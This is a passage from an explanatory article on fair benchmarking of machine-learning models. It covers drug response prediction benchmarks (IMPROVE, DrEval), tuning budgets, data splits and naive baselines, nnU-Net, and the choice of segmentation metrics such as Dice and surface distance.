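IMPROVE standardises less of the preprocessing. Each model still turns the benchmark data into inputs in its own way, which Partin and colleagues name as a limitation. UNO, for example, receives gene activity, while tCNNs receives mutations and the number of copies of each gene. IMPROVE therefore compares complete systems, as the Columbia benchmark does, although every model uses the same data sources, splits and scoring.

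A mistake in shared code can change the score of every model. *IMPROVE* (2025), an account by the engineer who led the software work, describes automatic tests that run whenever someone proposes a change to the package. The tests check that the loaders return the expected data and that the metrics are correct on known inputs.

### Training on one screen and testing on another

Partin and colleagues trained each model on every screen and tested it on all five. They collected the results in a table called G, with one row for each training screen and one column for each test screen:

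g[s, t] = the average R² of ten models trained on screen s and tested on screen t

The ten models come from the ten stored splits. When s and t are the same, each model is tested on its own held-out tenth of the screen. Otherwise, it is tested on all of the other screen. This takes 50 training runs per architecture.

Here are the entries of UNO's table for three of the screens, as far as the study's text gives them:

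| R² for UNO | Tested on CTRPv2 | Tested on CCLE | Tested on gCSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CTRPv2 | 0.841 | 0.631 | 0.44 |
| Trained on gCSI | −1.41 | not given | 0.774 |

When trained on CTRPv2, UNO explains 84% of the variance in new CTRPv2 responses, 63% in CCLE and 44% in gCSI. When trained on gCSI, it does well on gCSI but fails on CTRPv2, with an R² of −1.41. Its total squared error there is 2.41 times that of always predicting the average CTRPv2 response.

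Partin and colleagues summarise G in three further ways. The aggregated score G_a is the average of a row without the entry for the training screen itself:

G_a[s] = the sum of g[s, t] over the other four screens, divided by 4

The normalised table G_n divides each entry by the score on the training screen:

G_n[s, t] = g[s, t] / g[s, s]

UNO keeps about three quarters of its performance on CCLE (normalised score 0.631 / 0.841 = 0.75) and about half on gCSI (0.44 / 0.841 = 0.52). G_na is the average of the normalised scores over the other four screens, which equals G_a[s] / g[s, s].

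The normalised score can be misleadingly high for a model that does badly on its own screen, because the score is divided by the model's R² there. A model with an R² of 0.10 on its own screen and 0.09 elsewhere would score 0.90, although it predicts almost nothing. Partin and colleagues warn about this and give tCNNs as the example. The table shows three models trained on GDSCv1. The value of G_a for tCNNs can be calculated from the other two numbers in its row.

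| Trained on GDSCv1 | R² on GDSCv1 | G_a | G_na |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| GraphDRP | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| tCNNs | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

If tCNNs had scored 0.69 on GDSCv1, as LightGBM did, its results on the other screens would have given it a G_na of 0.71. Dividing by a small GDSCv1 score therefore explains only part of its high G_na. The rest comes from its average R² of 0.49 on the other screens, which is higher than LightGBM's. This is surprising because Partin and colleagues count tCNNs among the weaker models across screens.

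When a model's R² on another screen is negative, dividing by its R² on the training screen lowers the score of a model with a weak training-screen result instead of raising it. If two models both have an R² of −0.5 on another screen, the one that scores 0.8 on its training screen gets −0.63 and the one that scores 0.5 gets −1. The normalised score is therefore best read beside G and G_a.

### Shared drugs and new drugs

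UNO's results on CTRPv2 and gCSI depend heavily on which screen is used for training and which for testing. Partin and colleagues attribute much of this to drug coverage, the share of the test screen's drugs that also appear in the training screen. CTRPv2 contains 12 of gCSI's 16 drugs (75%), but those 12 make up only about 2% of CTRPv2's 494 drugs, so a model trained on gCSI has to predict the effects of hundreds of drugs that were not in its training data.

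Across all pairs of different screens, UNO's R² had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with drug coverage and 0.83 with cell-line coverage. For other models, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.95 for drugs and 0.75 to 0.83 for cell lines. These correlations do not prove that coverage causes good transfer, because the screens with the most drugs also have the most measurements and the comparison uses only 20 pairs.

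Adding drugs to the training data is a more direct test. Lavelle, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling*, enlarged the IMPROVE data to 5.46 million experiments with 53,949 drugs. One screen, NCI60, supplied 78% of the experiments and nearly all the new drugs. They trained UNO and GraphDRP on the original and the enlarged data and tested them on the same measurements from the older screens:

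| R² on the shared test data | UNO, original | UNO, enlarged | GraphDRP, original | GraphDRP, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar drugs and cell lines in new pairs | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| New cell lines | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| New drugs | 0.03 | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| New drugs and new cell lines | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.26 | 0.08 |

The enlarged dataset improved predictions for new drugs but made them slightly worse elsewhere. Most of the ten test folds improved for new drugs, but the size of the gain is uncertain because R² had a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.31 across folds.

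GraphDRP beat UNO by 0.04 on familiar drugs with the original data and was 0.01 behind with the enlarged data. Lavelle and colleagues suggest that scores on familiar drugs fell because NCI60 measured cell survival with a different test. Another possible cause is that they used each model's default settings from earlier work, which may suit a smaller dataset. They changed only the batch size, and they acknowledge that the computation needed to train on millions of experiments left little room for tuning.

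With a shared training recipe, the best model also differed between datasets. Zhu, Marlor and colleagues (2026), in *PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction*, trained six models on cell lines and tested them on organoids, small three-dimensional cultures grown from patients' tumours. The five neural networks had the same batch size, maximum training length and early-stopping rule. On held-out cell line data, all six models had an R² between 0.73 and 0.79, with LightGBM last. On four organoid datasets, the six models' average R² was 0.25, −0.26, 0.24 and 0.07, and LightGBM came first on two of the datasets.

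No training code can close this gap completely. Zhu and colleagues had three laboratories measure many of the same combinations of drug and culture, and the correlation between two laboratories' results was only 0.37 to 0.65.

### What equal tuning requires

Partin and colleagues adjusted at most three settings of each neural network: the batch size (how many samples the network processes before each update), the learning rate (how large each update is) and the dropout rate (how much of the network is randomly switched off during training). They started from the values in the original papers and tuned them by hand, without a systematic search.

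Hyperparameter search can matter as much as the architecture. Suppose a group compares two identical models whose R² has a standard deviation of 0.02 across randomly chosen settings. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 random settings will on average score about 0.03 above the mean, and the best of 100 about 0.05 above it. A group that tries 100 settings for one model and a single setting for the other would therefore on average report a gain of about 0.05, even though the models are identical. Published defaults usually beat random settings, so the advantage would tend to be smaller. But in the IMPROVE benchmark, the average R² scores of the five best models within a single screen range only from 0.752 to 0.785.

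The tuning budget is how much searching each model gets. Researchers can count it in configurations, as YAIB does, or mainly in computing time, as TabBioMed does. Neither measure is neutral when models train at different speeds. If one model trains in a minute and another in 20 minutes, ten hours allow 600 configurations of the fast model and 30 of the slow one. Trying 30 configurations of each takes half an hour for the fast model and ten hours for the slow one.

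The search space is the list of settings and values that the search may try. Thirty trials cover almost half of the 64 combinations for a model with three settings and four candidate values for each, but less than 1% of the 4,096 combinations for a model with six such settings. Including each model's published settings in its search space at least guarantees that tuning starts from settings its developers found to work.

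Early stopping ends training when the error on the validation data has not improved for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), called the patience. All IMPROVE models use it and keep the version with the lowest validation error. At the same batch size, the same patience allows fewer updates on a smaller dataset. With the batch size of 256 and patience of 20 epochs that Zhu and colleagues used, a network training on IMPROVE's CTRPv2 split could make about 17,900 updates without improvement before stopping, compared with about 320 on gCSI. A network that improves irregularly may therefore stop too soon on the smaller screen.

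Tuning and final evaluation also need separate data. If researchers try 30 configurations and report the best cross-validated score, that score is too high even when every configuration is equally good. Suppose each has a true AUROC of 0.80 and its measured score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 30 scores will be about 0.82 on average. In practice the configurations are tested on the same patients, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. The bias grows with the number of configurations, so it favours the model for which more were tried.

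Nested cross-validation avoids this by placing one cross-validation inside another:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside as the test part.
2. Within the other four parts, run a three-fold cross-validation for each of the 30 configurations and choose the best.
3. Retrain the model with that configuration on all four parts.
4. Score it once on the test part.
5. Repeat with each of the other parts as the test part and average the five scores.

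The configuration may differ from round to round, so the final score describes the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than one set of hyperparameters. The inner folds have to follow the same rule as the outer ones. For example, if the test part contains only new patients, the inner validation data should too, or the search will choose settings that suit familiar patients. A network with early stopping also needs either validation data in step 3 or a fixed number of epochs taken from step 2.

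Each model needs 5 × (30 × 3 + 1) = 455 training runs. IMPROVE's cross-screen design needs 50 runs per model. Trying 30 configurations on the validation data of each split would raise that to 1,500 per model, or 10,500 for all seven models.

DrEval, the drug response benchmark of Bernett and colleagues, includes a standard hyperparameter search. According to nf-core, which hosts the benchmark's workflow, DrEval tunes every model and baseline by cross-validation, retrains each one on the whole training set and then scores it on the test set. Tuning the baselines matters as much as tuning the new models, because an untuned baseline is easy to beat. The choice of search metric also matters, since the settings with the smallest squared error may not rank drugs best. DrEvalPy, the Python version, uses root mean squared error unless the user picks another metric.

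The manual tuning in IMPROVE limits what we can conclude from its ranking. Five of the six networks came from papers that trained on GDSC data and predicted the IC50, whereas in the benchmark they predict the area under the curve on five different screens. Settings that were good for the original task may be poor for the new one, and more so for some models than others. Partin and colleagues themselves advise caution about declaring any model superior, and Bernett and colleagues also object to the benchmark's random splits. Given these doubts, the differences among the five best networks and LightGBM are too small to be reliable.

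The large drop in performance between screens is a more reliable finding because every model shows it. Better tuning might not reduce it much, since the validation data come from the training screen, and settings that fit that screen more closely could transfer worse to others. IMPROVE's documentation now includes a workflow for automatic tuning with DeepHyper, so other groups can test this.

### Rules instead of settings in medical imaging

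Researchers in medical image segmentation approached equal tuning differently. A segmentation model labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan, for instance as liver, tumour or background. Many build on U-Net, a convolutional network from 2015. Convolutional networks detect local patterns by sliding small filters over the image. U-Net shrinks the image in steps to capture the surrounding context, then enlarges it again while restoring fine detail.

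Applying a U-Net to a new kind of scan involves many decisions about preprocessing, architecture and training. Isensee, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *nnU-Net*, replaced most of these decisions with rules. The name stands for "no-new-Net", because the network itself is a plain U-Net. The program measures the training scans and configures itself:

- **Voxel size.** It resamples all scans to the median spacing of the dataset. If the median distance between slices is 3 millimetres, a scan with 60 slices at 5 millimetres becomes one with 100 slices.
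- **Brightness.** Values in computed tomography (CT) have a physical meaning, so the program clips extreme values and scales all scans by a common mean and standard deviation from the training data. Magnetic resonance images have no such fixed scale, so it uses each image's own mean and standard deviation.
- **Patch and network size.** A whole scan rarely fits into a graphics card's memory, so the network trains on blocks cut from it. The program derives the block size, the batch size and the number of shrinking steps from the typical scan size and the available memory.
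- **Choice of model.** It trains two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions and uses cross-validation on the training scans to choose one version or a combination.

Some parts of the recipe, such as the error function and the optimiser, stay the same for every dataset. Other settings differ between liver scans and heart scans, but nobody adjusts them by hand.

Isensee and colleagues tested this in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition with ten tasks that allowed no manual changes between datasets. When they submitted their paper, nnU-Net had the highest average Dice score (a measure of overlap with the expert's outline) for every structure in the seven tasks of the first phase, except one class of brain tumour tissue.

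In the following years, many papers presented architectures with transformer or Mamba layers that seemed to beat the U-Net. Isensee and colleagues checked these claims in *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) by retraining convolutional, transformer and Mamba networks under controlled conditions on six datasets. Many of the claimed improvements disappeared. Convolutional U-Nets, including modernised versions, did best when trained in the nnU-Net framework and enlarged to use current hardware. The original papers had often compared a new network with a badly configured U-Net, used too few or unsuitable datasets, or ignored differences in computing resources.

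U-Mamba combines Mamba layers with a U-Net that has residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. In one experiment, researchers removed the Mamba layers and kept the rest. The scores hardly changed, so the Mamba layers were not the source of U-Mamba's gain over the original nnU-Net.

Transformer developers could object that the nnU-Net rules were worked out on convolutional networks and might suit those networks better, and that the people running the comparison also maintain nnU-Net. This is a fair objection to the ranking of whole architectures, because the choice of a common pipeline can determine which model ranks first, as in the invented example of the previous section. The objection is weaker against the U-Mamba experiment, because the two versions shared their preprocessing and training and differed only in the layers being tested.

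The models being compared also need matching computing resources. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, larger versions of the U-Net generally scored higher than the original on the harder datasets, so a new network that uses three times as much graphics memory as its baseline could score higher just because it is larger.

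## Splits and baselines in drug response prediction

Two groups can use the same code, data and tuning budget and still publish misleading scores, because they also choose which measurements to test on and which simple method to compare against. Branson, Cutillas and Bessant (2025), in *Understanding the sources of performance in deep drug response models*, retrained GraphDRP, one of the networks in the IMPROVE benchmark, on the GDSC2 screen. When the test set contained random pairs of drugs and cell lines, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.93. On cell lines not in the training data, the correlation averaged 0.87 when calculated within each cell line, but only 0.22 when calculated within each drug.

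All three numbers are correct, but only the last measures how well the network predicts which tumours a given drug will work on. A model can score 0.87 without any information about the tumours, since a rule that ignores the cell line and predicts the drug's average response in the training data scored 0.88.

### From surviving cells to one number

In this invented experiment, a laboratory exposes one cell line to five doses of a drug and counts the surviving cells as a share of the untreated ones:

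| Dose (micromolar) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells alive | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Researchers plot these points against the logarithm of the dose and usually fit an S-shaped curve through them. Joining the points with straight lines instead keeps the arithmetic simple. Survival then passes 0.5 halfway between 1 and 10 on the logarithmic scale, so the IC50 is about 3.2 micromolar. The area under the curve, divided by the width of the dose range, is the average height of the four segments: (0.975 + 0.825 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.63. A drug with no effect would score 1.

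If the laboratory had stopped at 10 micromolar, the same cells and readings would give an area of 0.77. If it had stopped at 1 micromolar, the area would be 0.90 and the software would have to extrapolate the IC50, which would lie outside the tested range. Sada Del Real, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models and deep learning for cancer drug response prediction*, describe this problem in the data for DrugCell, whose developers calculated each area over that experiment's own dose range. They recommend integrating every fitted curve over one fixed range, such as 100 picomolar to 100 micromolar. This makes the areas comparable, although part of the area is extrapolated for any drug tested over a narrower range.

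Extrapolation is even more common with the IC50. Codice, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) found in *The specification game* that 62% of the IC50 values in their GDSC data were higher than the highest dose tested. In CCLE, 55% exceeded the highest dose, and the dataset lists the highest dose instead.

Researchers then rescale the response in different ways. If a model's prediction for the natural logarithm of the IC50 is too high by 1, the predicted concentration is 2.7 times too high. If the logarithms in the dataset run from −8 to 12, scaling them to between 0 and 1 turns this error into 0.05. If their standard deviation is 2.5, z-scores turn the same error into 0.4. R² and correlation are the same on both scales, but root mean squared errors can't be compared between papers that use different scales.

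Some conversions change R² as well. Codice and colleagues used the tCNNs conversion, which turns each IC50, y, into 1 / (1 + y^−0.1). With y in micromolar, 1 becomes 0.50 and 10 becomes 0.56, so a tenfold error in concentration becomes an error of 0.06.

Sorting responses into "sensitive" and "resistant" also requires choosing cutoffs. Sada Del Real and colleagues describe one scheme that labels the lowest quarter of values sensitive and the highest quarter resistant. A cell line at the 30th percentile gets neither label under this scheme, but a median split would label it sensitive. Leaving out the middle half also makes the test easier, because it removes the doubtful cases.

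### One procedure for every curve

DrEval, the benchmark of Bernett and colleagues, starts from the raw survival measurements where they are available. It divides each measurement by the untreated control and passes the results to CurveCurator, a program that fits one curve to all repeats of the same experiment. Averaging the repeats first, as is usual, hides any disagreement between them. CurveCurator also calculates how well the data support an S-shaped response, and users can filter out poor curves. DrEval discards IC50 values more than tenfold outside the tested range.

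The result is one set of response values calculated the same way for seven screens. DrEvalPy uses these refitted values by default, according to its documentation, but users can turn refitting off to get the originally published ones. All models in DrEval must predict the same response, but each prepares its own inputs, so DrEval, like IMPROVE, compares complete systems.

Refitting cannot undo differences in laboratory methods, and it removes unreliable curves only if the user asks for a filter. Bernett and colleagues applied no filter in their main benchmark so that it stayed comparable with earlier studies.

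### Four ways to hold out data

DrEval offers four splits, each for a different use:

| Split | What is new in the test set | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Only the combination of drug and cell line | Filling gaps in an incomplete screen |
| Unseen cell lines | The cell line | Choosing treatment for a new patient |
| Unseen tissues | Every cell line from that tissue | Repurposing a drug for another type of cancer |
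| Unseen drugs | The drug | Predicting the effect of a new compound |

Researchers do not fully agree on which split suits which use. Branson and colleagues link random pairs to repurposing, because a screen rarely covers every combination of drug and cell line and a model could find promising ones among those left untested. Bernett and colleagues link repurposing only to unseen tissues, which is a stricter test. If the training data include a drug's success on forty lung cancer lines, a model needs little else to predict that it will work on the forty-first, but repurposing usually means trying a drug on a cancer for which no such results exist.

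Repeat experiments on the same drug and cell line must stay on the same side of a split. When a training set combines several screens, a drug held out from one screen may still appear in another, so Lavelle and colleagues removed each held-out drug and cell line from every source. DrEval maps drugs and cell lines to identifiers from public databases; otherwise, a drug listed under two names could end up on both sides of the split.

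Sada Del Real and colleagues list 24 published models with their splits and metrics. Developers tested 21 of them on random splits and 14 on unseen cell lines or drugs. They reported scores for individual drugs for only eight.

### Many curves from few cell lines

CTRPv2 contains roughly 400,000 response curves, but they cover only 886 cell lines and 545 drugs. A large neural network trained on all the curves still has only 886 examples to learn from when it must predict the response of a new cell line, and only 545 when it must predict the response to a new drug. Treating the curves as independent samples is called pseudoreplication.

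Pseudoreplication also distorts significance tests. Suppose a test set has 100 cell lines with 400 curves each, and the errors on curves from the same line have a correlation of 0.05 because some lines are generally harder to predict. A standard formula gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 400 curves per cell line and a correlation of 0.05 between curves from the same line, 40,000 curves carry about as much information as 40,000 / (1 + 399 × 0.05), or about 1,900, independent curves. A test that treats all 40,000 as independent would make the margin of error almost five times too small and could make a trivial difference between two models appear significant.

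Bernett and colleagues avoid this by ranking the models by squared error in each of ten cross-validation folds and testing whether the ranks differ more than expected by chance. This is much more cautious, but still imperfect because the folds' training sets overlap.

### A predictor without biology

Some drugs kill most cells at low doses, and some cell lines resist most drugs. DrEval's main baseline, the naive mean-effects predictor, uses only these two facts. It starts from the overall mean μ, then adds the cell line's difference from that mean and the drug's difference from it:

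prediction = μ + (cell-line mean − μ) + (drug mean − μ) = cell-line mean + drug mean − μ

All means come from the training data. For an unseen cell line or drug, the predictor uses μ in place of the unknown mean, so for an unseen cell line it predicts the drug's mean.

Here is an invented screen with three drugs and three cell lines. To keep the example small, the means come from the whole table.

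| Measured log IC50 (invented) | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Drug mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | −3 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| Drug B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Drug C | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Cell-line mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For drug B on line 3, the naive prediction is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the measured value is 3. Over the nine cells, the squared errors add up to 6. The squared differences between the measured values and their mean add up to 108, so the R² is 1 − 6/108 = 0.94.

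A neural network might make these predictions for the same screen:

| Predicted log IC50 (invented) | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| Drug B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Drug C | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Over all nine drug–cell line pairs, the correlation between predicted and measured values is 0.84 and the R² is 0.69, but within each drug the correlation is −1. For all three drugs, the network predicts that the most sensitive cell line is the most resistant, so a doctor who followed it would give each drug to the wrong patients. The overall score is high only because the network has learned that drug A is potent and drug C is weak. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups.

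DrEval's normalised R² reveals the problem by subtracting the naive predictions from both the measured and the predicted values before calculating R². Because this shifts both values by the same amount, the network's squared errors still sum to 34. But the measured values now vary much less, and their sum of squares falls from 108 to 6, so the normalised R² is 1 − 34/6 = −4.7.

Apart from a small correction when the naive errors do not average zero, the normalised R² is therefore the share of the naive predictor's squared error that a model removes. It can also be calculated from two ordinary scores:

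normalised R² = (R² of the model − R² of the naive predictor) / (1 − R² of the naive predictor)

If the naive predictor has an R² of 0.736, a model with 0.80 has a normalised R² of 0.24.

### What DrEval found

Bernett and colleagues trained and tested models on CTRPv2 to predict the logarithm of the IC50 under all four splits. They compared three published models with simpler neural networks, elastic net, a random forest (the average of many decision trees) and other standard methods. Of the published models, SRMF predicts from the similarities between drugs and between cell lines, SuperFELTR trains a separate network for each drug, and DIPK is a large neural network that combines gene activity, gene interactions and drug structure.

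On random drug and cell-line pairs, the naive mean-effects predictor had an R² of 0.736. Drug means alone reached 0.675 and cell-line means alone 0.060, so differences between drugs account for most of the variation. About half of the tested models were not significantly better than the naive predictor.

DIPK's overall correlation on random pairs was 0.91, but an R² of 0.736 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86, so DIPK's lead was much smaller than it looks from the 0.91 alone. Its correlation was 0.89 within each cell line and only 0.56 within each drug, the same pattern as in the invented screen but less extreme.

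On unseen cell lines, DIPK's normalised R² was 11% and the tuned random forest's was 19%, which no model beat. The 19% may overstate how much the forest learned about particular drugs. The naive predictor has no mean for a new cell line, so a model can also raise its score by predicting that a line is generally resistant. On random pairs, adding cell-line means to drug means removed (0.736 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675), or 19%, of the remaining error. A model that recognised generally resistant cells but had learned nothing about how they respond to individual drugs might therefore do about as well as the random forest.

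Some of the forest's success also came from recognising tissues. When the test set contained only tissues missing from the training data, the forest's normalised correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.29, and every model's normalised R² was below 8%. DrEvalPy now includes a stricter baseline that predicts the average response for each combination of tissue and drug. According to its documentation, this is the strongest naive predictor for unseen cell lines.

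On unseen drugs, no model was significantly better than the naive predictor, and R² was close to zero for all of them. A test for any difference among the 11 entries gave a p-value of 0.74.

Bernett and colleagues also shuffled one type of input at a time and retrained the models. Gene activity mattered most for unseen cell lines. A random forest gained nothing from also receiving mutations, gene copy numbers and DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA), and DIPK gained nothing from its gene-interaction module.

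Branson and colleagues found much the same on GDSC2. On unseen cell lines, DeepTTA, a network that uses gene activity, had an R² of 0.74 within cell lines, against 0.64 for the drug average. Its correlation within drugs was 0.52. GraphDRP and tCNNs, which use mutations and copy numbers instead, both had a lower R² than the drug average, but a higher one when Branson and colleagues gave them gene activity. This suggests that tCNNs' weak results in the IMPROVE benchmark may be partly due to its inputs.

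Replacing DeepTTA's drug structures with arbitrary labels did not change its performance on unseen cell lines. On randomly held-out pairs, a plain network given only labels for the drug and the cell line had an R² of 0.880, compared with 0.866 for the best of the three published models. Drug structures did give a small but consistent benefit when Branson and colleagues classified responses as sensitive or resistant, so these models can learn some chemistry.

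### Averaging within drugs or within cell lines

Codice and colleagues scored the same predictions over the whole test set, within each drug and within each cell line. They used 172,114 responses from 948 GDSC cell lines and 223 drugs. A dummy model that predicted each drug's average had an overall correlation of 0.85 on unseen cell lines and zero within drugs. Their own network, NxtDRP, had the same two scores when it received no information about the cells. Adding gene activity and protein data raised the overall correlation only to 0.87, but the correlation within drugs rose from 0 to 0.33. Judged by the overall score alone, the biological data would have seemed to add little.

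Drugs tend to rank in a similar order across cell lines. *The specification game* reports an average correlation of 0.885 between drug rankings on different lines, and *Overcoming limitations in current measures of drug response* (2024) shows that even a bladder cancer line and a brain tumour line have very similar IC50 profiles. A model can therefore score well within each cell line by learning a single ranking of the drugs.

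On unseen drugs, a model can take the same shortcut using cell-line averages. A dummy model that predicted each cell line's average response had a correlation of about 0.50 within drugs and zero within cell lines. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026) reports a higher figure, 0.645, for a similar rule. Codice and colleagues therefore recommend judging models within drugs when the cell lines are new, and within cell lines when the drugs are new, because the matching dummy model then scores zero.

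Branson and colleagues defend scores within cell lines for another purpose. A doctor choosing among known drugs for a new patient needs them ranked for that patient, and these scores measure the quality of the ranking. But drugs work at different concentrations, so a lower IC50 does not make a drug a better treatment. Bernett and colleagues add that cell survival does not measure a drug's toxicity to healthy tissue. A ranking by IC50 mostly reflects potency and is nearly the same for every patient, so scores within drugs are more informative for personalised treatment.

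Many papers still lead with an overall score. *Essentiality-driven prediction of anticancer drug responses in preclinical and clinical contexts* (2026) reports an R² of 0.764 on unseen cell lines for its model, DeepEEAA. To judge that number, a reader needs to know the R² from simply predicting each drug's average response on the same cell lines.

### The highest dose as a predictor

Scores on unseen drugs can also be misleading when the model predicts the IC50. Laboratories choose the dose range for each drug from what they already know about it, so they test weak drugs at higher doses. In GDSC, the highest tested dose has a correlation of 0.66 with the IC50. Codice and colleagues tried a dummy model that returned this dose as its prediction. It reached an overall correlation of 0.61 on unseen drugs, and no real model did better. Adding the highest dose to NxtDRP's inputs raised its overall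 correlation by 67%, to 0.60.

Scoring within cell lines would probably not expose this shortcut, because the highest dose differs between drugs. Codice and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the area under the curve instead of the IC50. Differences between drugs are smaller for the area but still larger than differences between cell lines, so the researchers still advise scoring within drugs and within cell lines. As the five-dose example showed, the area also varies with the dose range unless everyone uses the same one.

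### DrEval's objections to IMPROVE, and its own limits

Bernett and colleagues criticise IMPROVE for requiring separate scripts and a reimplementation for each model, and for lacking splits that match biological uses. The second criticism is more serious. IMPROVE's splits within a screen are random and its seven models do not include a mean predictor, so it is unclear how much of their scores within a screen comes from drug means. DrEval's 0.736 doesn't show this either, because it applies to a different response measure.

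IMPROVE's tests between screens are harder to pass by memorising drug and cell line pairs. They also measure how well a model transfers from one screen to another, which a single-screen split does not. Lavelle and colleagues have since used the enlarged IMPROVE data to test models on new drugs and new cell lines separately.

When Bernett and colleagues published DrEval, it included only three community models because published code is often hard to adapt. The documentation now lists nine. On DrEvalPy's project page, the developers offer chocolate to anyone whose model significantly beats the random forest on unseen cell lines or gradient boosting on unseen drugs, but anyone whose model does significantly worse than the drug average has to send them chocolate.

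A bigger weakness is that DrEval tunes models by grid search, which tries every combination from a short list of settings. That works for a random forest with few settings, but covers very little of the search space of a large neural network. Bernett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their conclusions about deep learning. Their finding that no model beat the random forest is therefore less certain than their finding that drug means explain most of the variance, which involves no tuning.

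The test on unseen drugs has weaknesses too. Two drugs with nearly the same structure can fall on different sides of the split, which makes the task easier than predicting responses to a truly new compound. Many drugs in the screens are inactive on almost every cell line, and DrEvalPy's documentation warns that they can inflate the scores. DrEvalPy offers versions of CTRPv2 without these drugs, but according to its documentation, scores for unseen drugs on those versions are also optimistic because the filter used the responses to choose the drugs.

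Models still transferred poorly between screens after the common curve fitting. Differences in the models' inputs cannot explain this for CTRPv1 and CCLE, because their cell-line descriptions came from the same source as those for CTRPv2. Results were similar for the IC50, the area and a third response measure. Random forests and gradient boosting transferred best. Scores fell further on samples from leukaemia patients and from breast tumours grown in mice, which are closer to the clinic.

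Part of the remaining error is measurement noise. Tran and Klau (2025), in *Drug response prediction*, compared repeat experiments within GDSC2 and found an average correlation of 0.56 for the IC50 and 0.47 for the area. If repeats agreed equally poorly on the differences between cell lines for a single drug, even a perfect model could explain only about 56% of those differences in the IC50. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* reports higher agreement between repeats, about 0.75. By either estimate, the random forest's 19% on unseen cell lines is more than 19% of what a model could achieve.

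## Choosing metrics and computing them the same way

The same drug response predictions can look good when scored over a whole test set and mediocre when scored within each drug. Researchers who want comparable scores have to choose a metric that fits the model's purpose. They also have to compute it the same way, because two programs can return different numbers under the same metric name.

### Two lesions, two rankings

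In an invented example, a brain scan shows two metastases, tumours that have spread from another organ. On one slice, the larger lesion measures 20 by 20 millimetres and the smaller one 2 by 2, and they are 30 millimetres apart. Each pixel covers one square millimetre, so a radiologist's outlines contain 404 pixels. Model X marks the large lesion perfectly and misses the small one. Model Y finds both but draws the large one a millimetre too narrow.

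Most researchers would compare the two models with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the set of pixels that the radiologist marked, B is the set that the model marked, and |A| is the number of pixels in A. Model X scores 2 × 400 / (404 + 400) = 0.995 and model Y scores 2 × 384 / (404 + 384) = 0.975.

Boundary metrics compare the outlines of two segmentations. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. Normalised surface distance is the share of the two outlines that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other, so 1 is best.

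| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dice over all pixels | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Hausdorff distance | 32 mm | 1 mm |
| Normalised surface distance, 1 mm tolerance | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Lesions found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Dice averaged over lesions | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Model X scores higher than model Y on Dice, although it misses a small second tumour that might go untreated if a doctor relied on the model. Y scores higher on normalised surface distance, but X still gets 0.95 because a small lesion has a short outline. The missed lesion becomes obvious only in a lesion count or a score averaged over lesions.

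Dice also penalises the same boundary error more heavily in small structures. If a model draws a large and a small lesion each one millimetre too narrow, Dice can be 0.97 for the large one and 0.67 for the small one.

### Metrics Reloaded on the same scan

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) sets out a three-step procedure for choosing image analysis metrics. A large international group of specialists agreed on it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions until they reach a consensus. An online tool guides users through the procedure.

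The user begins by describing the problem, which must belong to one of four categories: classifying whole images, detecting objects, labelling every pixel (semantic segmentation), or finding and outlining each object separately (instance segmentation). Doctors who plan radiotherapy need every metastasis found and outlined, so the example is instance segmentation. If they needed only the total tumour volume, semantic segmentation would do. The user then fills in what Maier-Hein and colleagues call a problem fingerprint, a list of the properties that affect the choice of metric. For the metastases, the user would record that outlines matter, that some lesions are only a few pixels wide, and that some patients have no lesions.

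Next, the user follows a decision tree from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. Dice alone is a poor fit because the lesions are small, and a boundary metric is needed because the outline matters. A sensible set would be the share of lesions found, the number of false alarms per scan, and the normalised surface distance for each detected lesion.

Counting the lesions a model finds requires a rule for what qualifies as a find. A common rule sets a threshold on intersection over union, the number of pixels inside both the model's outline and the reference outline divided by the number inside at least one of them. According to Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the threshold is typically 0.1 or 0.5. If a model draws the 2-by-2 lesion one pixel too far to the right, the outlines share two of six pixels, which gives 0.33. The lesion is then counted as found at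 a threshold of 0.1 but missed at 0.5.

The last step is applying the metrics to a dataset. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn against ignoring the dataset's structure when averaging scores, for example when patients have different numbers of images or come from different hospitals. Averaging over individual metastases gives a patient with 40 metastases 20 times the weight of a patient with two.

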